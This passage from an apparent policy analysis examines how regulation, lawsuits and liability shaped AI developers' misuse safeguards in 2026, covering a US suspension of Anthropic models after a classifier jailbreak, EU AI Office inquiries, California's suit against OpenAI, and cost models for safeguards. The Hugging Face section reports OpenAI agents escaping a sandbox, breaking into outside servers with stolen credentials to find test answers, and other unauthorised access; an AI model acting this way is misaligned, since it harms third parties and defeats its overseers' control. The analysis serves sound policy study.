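Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a good argument that the jailbreak gave attackers little help they couldn't have got elsewhere. It is a weaker argument that the safeguards were robust, because the technique unlocked something the classifiers were supposed to block. Officials could reasonably have worried that someone would extend it to more dangerous requests, and three days after release nobody could be sure how far it would go. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from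 before and after the incident and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic describes CAISI's view accurately, the department suspended a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

The order's scope is also hard to explain by the jailbreak alone. Mythos 5's users already had lawful access to abilities that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to withhold, so a way around those classifiers gave no new reason to end those users' access. The order makes more sense if officials were worried about foreigners having the underlying model at all.

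### The suspicion of favouritism

Just Security describes a suspicion that senior administration officials were "picking favorites based on personal and political factors". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling", because the same government had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China but was now denying a model to close allies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, agreed that Anthropic had encouraged far-reaching controls with its own warnings about AI, but still called the order a significant step in the politicisation of AI.

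None of this proves a political motive. The complaint came from Amazon, a Glasswing partner, and concerned a real bypass. Anthropic was also not the only company under pressure. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. But it ordered Anthropic to withdraw products that customers were already using. Without a published rule on which jailbreaks justify a suspension, outsiders cannot tell whether the government would have treated another company the same way.

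The suspicion could affect spending on safeguards even if it is wrong. A developer has a reason to improve its classifiers if it thinks a suspension depends on how strong they are, but if it thinks political favour decides the matter, it may get more for its money by hiring lobbyists.

### What Anthropic changed

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the decision followed several weeks of discussions and new safeguards against cyber misuse. The two sides do not seem to have published a formal list of conditions, but Anthropic announced several commitments when the controls ended:

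- to give government partners earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before release
- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response
- to provide staff and computing power for joint testing and research
- to work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

Some of these commitments extend nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the order cannot take credit for all of them.

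The clearest change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That rate covers only the technique Anthropic built the classifier to stop, so it does not measure Fable 5's general robustness. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic says it will try to reduce this.

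Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began work on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A government could use such a scale to decide when to act, which would give developers a clearer target than they had in June.

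Anthropic paid no reported fine. It lost 19 days of sales of its newest models, though some customers presumably used its older ones instead. The order also left it with a lasting need for more staff and computing power, and with more wrongful refusals. It therefore made Anthropic spend more on at least one misuse safeguard, a classifier. But the order does not explain the company's largest reported effort on Fable 5, which came earlier. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards.

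### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines up to the ceiling in the AI Act, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. A regulation that took effect eight days later sets out how developers must give technical access, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a developer can respond before it is fined, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

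On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, titled "Simple request for information". GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, writes that the Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk and to have drafted the required documentation. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to mitigate serious risks.

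In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a summit in Dublin that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays press reports, adds that the Office had questioned the two companies about incidents over the summer in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and a recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had already seen documents that the companies volunteered and considered them insufficient.

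It is unclear whether these questions were part of the August requests or came later. The August requests went to dozens of companies and apparently also covered copyright, while the questions about agents concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the questioning of the two companies among recent developments on 24 November. The simplest explanation is that they received follow-up questions after a general round in August, but Virkkunen's description fits either possibility.

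Two of the topics she named, monitoring and external evaluation, bear on misuse safeguards. Answers about monitoring may show whether a company would notice a user who spends weeks asking about pathogens. Answers about external evaluation may show that a company used no outside testers because it considered its model similarly safe to an older one, which the Code accepts as a reason. The answers could expose weak safeguards, but only if the Office checks them. A company can describe its monitoring accurately and in detail even if attackers can easily avoid it by using several accounts.

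The AI Office can now demand access to a model, so it could check its safeguards by attacking the model itself, but this takes people with the right skills. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If the Code's safety chapter binds between 5 and 15 developers, as its drafters expected, there are about three to eight of these staff per developer, and they also have other duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, judged the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

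The Commission has also threatened stronger measures. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". But legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the agent incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's rules apply to models offered in the EU, while the models that attacked Hugging Face included a prototype that OpenAI had not released. A jailbreak of a model offered in the EU would not raise this problem.

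The Office told the AI Act's Advisory Forum about its enforcement work on 16 November, but as of early December it does not seem to have announced a breach, a fine or an order to change a safeguard. Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out that a request for information is not a finding against anyone. So far, answering the requests has mainly taken up the time of developers' lawyers and engineers.

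### The Hugging Face hack

California's case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability. To measure what the models could do, the company switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

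The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, might be storing the answers to their test, and broke into its servers using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

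The hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. State officials used their general powers to investigate instead. Fifteen states jointly demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach* reports that the states also urged OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show they were safe. OpenAI replied that it had never intended to release the prototype and had deactivated and encrypted it.

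### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed signs beforehand that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI and others have since discovered similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases of health information, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

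California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as failing to contain its models. OpenAI had said it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, it broke its internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

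The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so it can cover a misleading promise about safety. A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers the community, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. Neither law requires California to show that the incident met SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

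SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or opening paragraphs. The state may still rely on it, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice was unlawful. The claims about misleading statements and broken internal policies resemble two of SB 53's prohibitions. If the state does not use SB 53, possible reasons include the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and the possibility that "internal policies" includes rules OpenAI never published in its safety framework.

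*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from those the state considers risky, and pay civil penalties. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said that since the hack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. These changes came before the suit, although the states' earlier investigations could have encouraged them.

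The suit puts little direct pressure on OpenAI to improve its misuse safeguards. The complaint says that OpenAI uses safeguards to reduce the risks of its public models, and objects that it removes them during experiments. But testers often need to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and the EU Code tells developers to give their evaluators a version without them. The sensible response to the suit is to build a better sandbox and monitor it more closely, which would not stop customers from using jailbreaks.

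The claim about misleading statements could matter more. If the court accepts it, California could use the same argument against a company that advertises strong protection against jailbreaks while its own tests show otherwise. The company could respond by strengthening the protection or by saying less about it.

### The actions sorted by trigger

California does not seem to have sought a penalty under SB 53 itself in the law's first eleven months. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had breached the law, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *Fortune*). The authorities have mostly responded to incidents that were already public or that another company had reported to them. None of their actions began with an official test of a safeguard.

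The table separates failures of misuse safeguards from failures to contain a model during testing. It lists the AI Office's general requests under "missing documents" because the Office was seeking information, although it had not accused the companies of breaking a duty to provide that information.

| Trigger | Action | Legal basis | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | AI Office's requests to more than 30 developers | EU AI Act | No announced finding of breach |
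| Missing document, after failed containment | AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents | EU AI Act, though lawyers dispute whether it applies | No announced finding of breach |
| False statement and failed containment | California's suit against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance law | Case pending; OpenAI had already announced changes to its safeguards |
| Failed misuse safeguard | Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | Suspension for 19 days; a new classifier and closer cooperation with the government |

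## Weighing expected penalties against the cost of safeguards

A developer that cared only about money would buy a safeguard whenever it cost less than the legal losses it prevented. Outsiders have to guess most of the numbers in that comparison, but even rough guesses show which laws could cost a developer enough to affect its budget.

### A model of the developer's choice

Let x be the amount a developer spends on misuse safeguards in a year. Its total cost is

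C(x) = x + D(x) + F(x) + S(x)

where D is the damages it can expect to pay, F is the fines, and S is the loss from having to suspend a model. Each of these is a probability multiplied by an amount, so a 10% chance of losing $50 million counts as $5 million. Better safeguards should reduce all three. The developer chooses the x that gives the lowest total.

Expected damages depend on the liability rule. Let p(x) be the chance in a given year that the model contributes to a serious attack, H the harm the attack does, and A the most the company can pay. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, so

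D(x) = p(x) × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. Under negligence, the same formula applies while x is below the standard of care. Once x reaches the standard, D falls to zero, because a careful developer owes nothing. Both versions assume that the victims sue and can prove the model's role. If they would succeed only half the time, D is half as large.

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). This model simplifies his and adds fines and suspensions.

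### Why spending stops at the visible standard

The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, for a developer that can pay in full. The two negligence columns differ only in where the court sets the standard of care.

| Safeguard spending | Expected harm | Total cost, strict liability | Total cost, negligence with standard at 50 | Total cost, negligence with standard at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
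| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 50 | 200 | 250 | **50** | 250 |
| 100 | 120 | **220** | 100 | **100** |
| 150 | 90 | 240 | 150 | 150 |

Under strict liability, the developer spends $100 million on safeguards. Raising spending from $50 million to $100 million prevents $80 million of expected harm that the developer would otherwise have to pay for. Another $50 million would prevent only $30 million more.

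If the standard of care requires $50 million of spending on safeguards, a developer under a negligence rule will spend only that much. Spending another $50 million would prevent $80 million of harm, but the developer gains nothing from it because it no longer has to pay for that harm.

Under Learned Hand's formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which would put the standard at $100 million. Shavell showed that if a court applied the formula perfectly, negligence would lead to the same spending as strict liability. His analysis also implies that a careful developer has less reason under negligence to limit how widely it releases the model, because it doesn't pay for the $120 million of expected harm that its safeguards fail to prevent.

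Courts cannot observe expected harm, so a jury will rely on what it can see, such as industry custom and the developer's own promises. These are likely to set the standard even if meeting them costs only $50 million and the right amount to spend is $100 million. Similarly, the AI Office has no reason to fine a developer whose safeguards it already accepts.

Uncertainty about the legal standard can lead developers to spend more on safeguards. Suppose the developer in the table spends $50 million but sees a 30% chance that a jury would decide it should have spent $100 million. Its expected damages are 30% of $200 million, or $60 million, for a total of $110 million, so it does better to spend the full $100 million. At a 20% chance, the total is $90 million, so it keeps spending $50 million. Richard Craswell and John Calfee found in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that a little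 uncertainty tends to make companies take more care than the law requires, while a lot can make them take less.

### When damages exceed the company's assets

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Suppose the developer in the table could pay for only half of the harm from an attack. Under strict liability, its total cost would be $150 million if it spent $50 million on safeguards and $160 million if it spent $100 million, so it would cut its spending to $50 million. Under negligence with a standard of care of $100 million, it would still spend $100 million, because it would then owe no damages. This supports Ramakrishnan's argument that when damages are very large, negligence preserves the incentive to invest in safeguards better than strict liability does.

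Negligence liability also fails to motivate adequate safeguards if the company can pay for only a small enough share of the harm. If it could pay only a fifth, spending nothing on safeguards would cost it $80 million in expected damages, less than the $100 million needed to meet the standard. Shavell described both effects in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

The largest developers are far from this limit for most attacks. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Assuming courts awarded $10 million per death, an attack that killed twelve people would cost Anthropic $120 million, or less than 0.1% of that money. About 13,000 deaths would use up the whole sum.

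Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At the same assumed rate, the damages would be $10 trillion, about 76 times what Anthropic has. He points out that a company in this position has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. A safeguard that made such an attack less likely would still save the company money, but one that reduced the toll from a million deaths to 100,000 would not, because either death toll would bankrupt it.

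Cash is only a rough measure of the limit. Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, so its suppliers would compete with victims for whatever money was left. But its owners would also lose all their expected future profits, which may be worth far more to them than the cash. Smaller developers would reach their limit much sooner.

### A worked example

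Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard that costs $100 million a year and removes all risk of a fine or suspension. The developer's turnover is $40 billion, so the AI Act's 3% ceiling allows a fine of up to $1.2 billion. A suspension would last 19 days, as Anthropic's did in June 2026, and would affect models that earn $10 billion a year. Every number in the table is an assumption or is calculated from one, apart from the legal ceilings and the 19 days.

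| Legal risk | Loss if it happens | Chance per year without the safeguard | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine | $1.2 billion | 2% | $24 million |
| Suspension | About $520 million | 10% | $52 million |
| Damages | Not specified | Not specified | $5 million |
| SB 53 penalty | $1 million | 2% | $0.02 million |
| Total | | | About $81 million |

The safeguard costs $19 million more than it saves, so the law alone would not lead this developer to buy it. But a small increase in the chance of a fine, from 2% to about 3.6%, would make the safeguard pay for itself.

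The law can still determine whether a developer buys a safeguard, even if the expected legal savings don't cover its full cost. Suppose the developer also expects the safeguard to win or keep business worth $30 million a year. Together with the legal savings, that makes $111 million, so it buys the safeguard, which it would not have done without the law. The law changes this developer's decision whenever the business is worth between $19 million and $100 million. If it were worth less, the legal savings would not be enough, and if it were worth more, the developer would buy the safeguard anyway.

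### Which assumptions decide the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected saving | More than the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $81 million | No |
| Chance of an EU fine is 4% | $105 million | Yes |
| EU fine is a quarter of the maximum | $63 million | No |
| Chance of a suspension is 15% | $107 million | Yes |
| Chance of a suspension is 2% | $39 million | No |
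| SB 53 penalty is certain without the safeguard | $82 million | No |
| Safeguard cuts expected damages by $25 million | $101 million | Yes |
| Safeguard removes only half the risk of a fine or suspension | $43 million | No |
| Safeguard costs $50 million | $81 million | Yes |

The conclusion depends mostly on the chances of a fine and of a suspension, how much of those risks the safeguard removes, and what the safeguard costs. SB 53's penalty hardly matters, even if it is certain. Damages would have to be five times the assumed $5 million to change the conclusion, which is possible, since that figure is little more than a guess.

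The turnover figure is realistic. Anthropic earned $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), and Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. However, the ceiling is based on the previous year's turnover, so a company growing this fast faces a smaller maximum than one based on its current revenue.

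There is much less evidence about the chance of a fine. The AI Office has announced no fines in its first four months of enforcement, which is consistent with a yearly chance of 2% but also with 0.2% or 10%. The office might also begin with fines well below the maximum.

The 10% chance of a suspension is based on a single case. If 5 to 15 companies make systemic-risk models, as the Code's drafters expected, one suspension in a year is a rate of 7% to 20% per company. But one event is weak evidence of the true rate, and the Commerce Department may never use export controls in this way again.

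The most doubtful assumption is that a safeguard would remove the whole risk of suspension. Fable 5 already had strong safeguards when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors that its views on safety could themselves bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Better classifiers would not protect it from these reactions. If the safeguard in the example removed only half the risk of suspension, it would save $26 million less.

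The $520 million figure could also be too high or too low. It counts lost revenue and assumes that customers buy nothing instead, but some would use the company's older models, and others might leave for good. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a similar concern over Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, which the company thinks could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. If customers worth 1% of the $10 billion left for a year after a suspension, the loss would grow by $100 million.

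### What safeguards cost

The $100 million figure has some support in published data. The first constitutional classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, but Anthropic says its new system adds only about 1%. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models, the first system would cost almost $2.4 billion a year and the new one about $100 million. None of the changes in the table above would justify spending $2.4 billion. The drop in classifier costs has therefore done more to make the safeguard worth buying than doubling the maximum fine would.

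The savings came from several rounds of engineering. Cunningham and colleagues first built a classifier that reads each answer together with the user's request, which cost about 50% more to run than the previous system. The extra expense seems to have been worthwhile. Testers had found four jailbreaks that got detailed answers to every test question from the previous system, after an average of 27 hours. They found only one for the new classifier, after 100 hours, though they sent it only about a third as many prompts. Screening all traffic with a smaller classifier first, along with more efficient software and newer models, then cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Adding probes brought the total reduction to more than 40-fold.

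Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is harder to excuse when the precaution is cheaper, so published research that lowers the cost of safeguards can raise the standard of care for a whole industry without any change in the law. But Weil regards safety research as a public good, because competitors benefit from it without paying, and he expects most developers to invest too little in it even if they have to pay for the harm they cause.

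Wrongful refusals cost money too. If each one lost the developer a proportional share of its $40 billion in annual revenue, the first classifiers' rate of 0.38% would cost $152 million a year, and the new system's 0.05% would cost $20 million. The real loss could be smaller, because many users will rephrase their question, or larger, because a business that keeps running into refusals may cancel its contract.

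Delaying a release may be the most expensive precaution. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns investors in its filing that it may delay or restrict a release if its evaluations show a need for more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day. A 10% chance of a 19-day suspension has an expected cost of 1.9 days of sales, so delaying the release by a week to avoid that risk would lose more than it saved. A developer that thinks this way will prefer safeguards it can add without moving the release date, and will want its outside testers to finish quickly.

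### What insurance changes

Insurance increases the amount victims can collect and lets a developer pay a regular premium instead of bearing an uncertain loss. The effect on safeguards depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If all developers pay the same, insurance weakens their incentive to prevent attacks, because the insurer covers the losses. If the insurer tests the safeguards and charges less for better ones, better safeguards save the developer money every year, whether or not an attack happens.

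According to research described by the Institute for Law & AI, insurance improves safety when companies otherwise have too little reason to be careful. The institute gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door, though its owner isn't paid for that. An insurer covering the whole street does benefit, so it has a reason to pay for fire safety that no single owner has. Similarly, an insurer covering several AI developers would gain from research on jailbreaks that worked against all of them.

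At present, insurers are mostly trying to avoid the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a report in The Information that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS says insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal" when they could be setting standards for it.

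These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they may affect developers indirectly. A business that cannot insure against a model's mistakes has more reason to ask the developer to cover the loss. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that some of Anthropic's promises to cover such losses have no upper limit. These promises give Anthropic a direct financial interest in its customers' losses, although most of those losses will have nothing to do with weapons.

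Anthropic says in its filing that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that the whole insurance industry may be too small to cover a catastrophe involving AI (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurance has already failed to fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Semafor compares the shortage of coverage with the early years of cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers had little history to go on and lost a great deal of money. They adapted by raising premiums, covering less and collecting better data on risk. Insurers have much less to learn from with weapons uplift, because they can observe thousands of data breaches but hardly any attacks with a pathogen.

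The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered policies on the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer liability cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London. These policies mainly cover models that work badly. A model that gives an attacker accurate instructions for making a pathogen has not malfunctioned, so a developer could not count on such a policy to pay.

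In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes making insurance compulsory for developers and requiring more cover as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer could then release a model only if an insurer agreed to sell it a policy it could afford, so someone more cautious would share the decision. It is hard to decide how much cover to require. If the law required enough to cover a million deaths, no insurer could sell the policy and the requirement would amount to a ban. If it required $1 billion, insurers would have a reason to test safeguards against ordinary attacks, but they would lose no more than that amount even if an attack became a catastrophe.

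Weil rejects the solution Congress chose for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made it easier for victims of an accident to get compensation but capped what operators would owe. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate people, since it weakens operators' reason to prevent the harm. He adds that nuclear regulators at least know how to make a power plant safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for frontier AI.

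### What developers tell investors

A company that sells shares in the United States must disclose the risks to its business. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of such risks in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 in that of SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives the length of Anthropic's risk section as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public.

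The length of Anthropic's risk disclosures is weak evidence that the company expects to pay for misuse. As The Jerusalem Post points out, disclosing a risk helps protect a company from later lawsuits and does not mean the company expects it to happen. So lawyers have a reason to list everything. The content is more informative, because Anthropic tells investors that its most capable models could help people who want to build dangerous weapons, that users might get around its safeguards, and that a severe incident could lead to liability and regulatory costs. Like a safety framework, these warnings could help victims' lawyers show that an attack was foreseeable.

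SpaceX has gone further and reserved more than $500 million for possible losses in litigation, partly because of complaints that xAI's chatbot Grok created sexualized images, as Zeff and Dave (2026) report in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. US accounting rules generally require such a reserve only when a company considers a loss probable and can estimate it, so the reserve is much better evidence of expected losses than a warning. SpaceX also told investors that inquiries into Grok could make it lose access to some markets, and that this had already happened.

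The reserve also covers other disputes, so Grok's share of it is unknown, but even a small part of $500 million would pay for a lot of filtering. Sexualized images produce many victims, who can often tell that they were harmed and by which product, whereas victims of a biological attack might never learn that the attacker had used a model. The Grok case is therefore good evidence that weak safeguards can become a cost in a company's accounts, but weaker evidence of whether developers budget for weapons claims.

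### Whether liability makes other industries safer

Evidence from driving suggests that liability can save lives. Some US states adopted no-fault laws, which make each driver's own insurer pay for their injuries and make it harder to sue the other driver. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004) that the weaker liability under these laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%.

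Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that directly limited malpractice liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial increase in deaths or complications. The threat of lawsuits had apparently made doctors order more treatment without making patients safer. AI developers could react similarly by refusing harmless biology questions more often, which would look cautious to a jury but do little to stop a skilled attacker.

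Liability may also encourage people to invent safer methods. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that when US states limited the liability of healthcare providers, patents on medical devices fell. A doctor who worries less about being sued has less reason to pay for a safer device. This comparison is useful for AI because much recent progress in safeguards came from new designs.

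All three studies concern harms that happen often. Drivers and doctors see accidents, claims and premiums every year, and can adjust. An AI developer might use weak safeguards for a decade without facing a weapons claim, and then face one larger than it could pay. Liability probably has a weaker effect under those conditions, although nobody has been able to measure it.

A study of oil and gas drilling in Texas addresses the problem of limited assets more directly. The state began requiring insurance, which made it harder for producers to escape environmental costs by going bankrupt. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower found that small companies then produced less and did much less environmental damage, while most of their lost production moved to larger companies with better records. If AI developers respond similarly, compulsory insurance would change the behaviour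 of small companies with capable models more than that of Anthropic, which already has $131 billion to lose.

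## Judging whether the law changed what developers did

A developer that expects penalties has a reason to build safeguards, but it may have built them for another reason. The order of events, the developer's stated reasons, and the actions of developers the law didn't cover can help show whether the law made the difference, but each can mislead.

### Three checks and their weaknesses

A law cannot have motivated a safeguard that was built before anyone expected the law. But companies usually know about a law before it applies. Developers could read three drafts of the Code before the EU's model rules applied in August 2025, so a company that built a classifier early that year may have been preparing for them. A safeguard that appears just after a law may have had nothing to do with it, because engineers may have started on it long before.

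A close match between a developer's framework and a law does not show which influenced the other. Announcing a new version of its own framework, Anthropic (2026) says that the principles behind such voluntary policies helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. But copying from developers cannot explain everything in the Code. When it was published, CSET judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond what developers were doing.

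Developers' stated reasons are the most direct evidence of motive, but companies choose them with an audience in mind. A company that wants its customers' trust would rather say it acted out of caution than because its lawyers insisted. A company lobbying for a bill has an interest in saying the bill only requires what responsible companies already do. Stated reasons are more believable when they are awkward for whoever gives them.

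Comparing developers would best show a law's effect if they differed only in whether the law bound them, but no such pair exists. Developers also differ in how much money they have, how dangerous their models are and whether they publish the weights. Few leading companies are outside the law altogether because, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, the AI Act binds even those that refused to sign the Code.

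### Safeguards and laws on one timeline

Where possible, the timeline's dates for developers come from their own documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog that dates every version of the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* is undated, so the date in that row comes from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk, Strengthens Safety Measures*. The date California's governor signed SB 53 comes from Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the EU's two August dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

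| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first safety framework | Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul | Voluntary pledge |
| 2024 | EU adopts the AI Act | Law |
| 20 February 2025 | xAI publishes a draft framework | Framework |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates its ASL-3 protections | Safeguard |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI describes biology safeguards that already run on its o3 model | Safeguard |
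| 10 July 2025 | EU Code published | Law |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology | Safeguard |
| 2 August 2025 | EU model rules apply | Law |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI publishes its finished framework | Framework |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Law |
| End of December 2025 | xAI replaces its framework | Framework |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Law |
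| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Framework |
| 12 June 2026 | US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models | Government order |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI revises its framework | Framework |
| 1 July 2026 | Anthropic brings back Fable 5 with a new cyber classifier | Safeguard |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement begins | Law |

The first strong biology safeguards came with new models. Anthropic activated its protections when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI first relied on its own for ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT agent came out a week after the Code, but OpenAI had described the safeguards a month earlier. The timing of several frameworks matches the legal dates much more closely. xAI replaced its framework just before SB 53 took effect and revised it a month before EU enforcement. Anthropic also published a separate compliance document in December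 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect.

The new classifier on Fable 5 is the easiest safeguard to attribute to legal pressure, because Anthropic trained it to block the technique that had prompted the government's order. But that pressure had little to do with the three main regimes. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the order in effect created a licensing system without agreed thresholds or a formal testing process. It also cites an Axios report that officials had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

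### The reasons Anthropic and OpenAI gave

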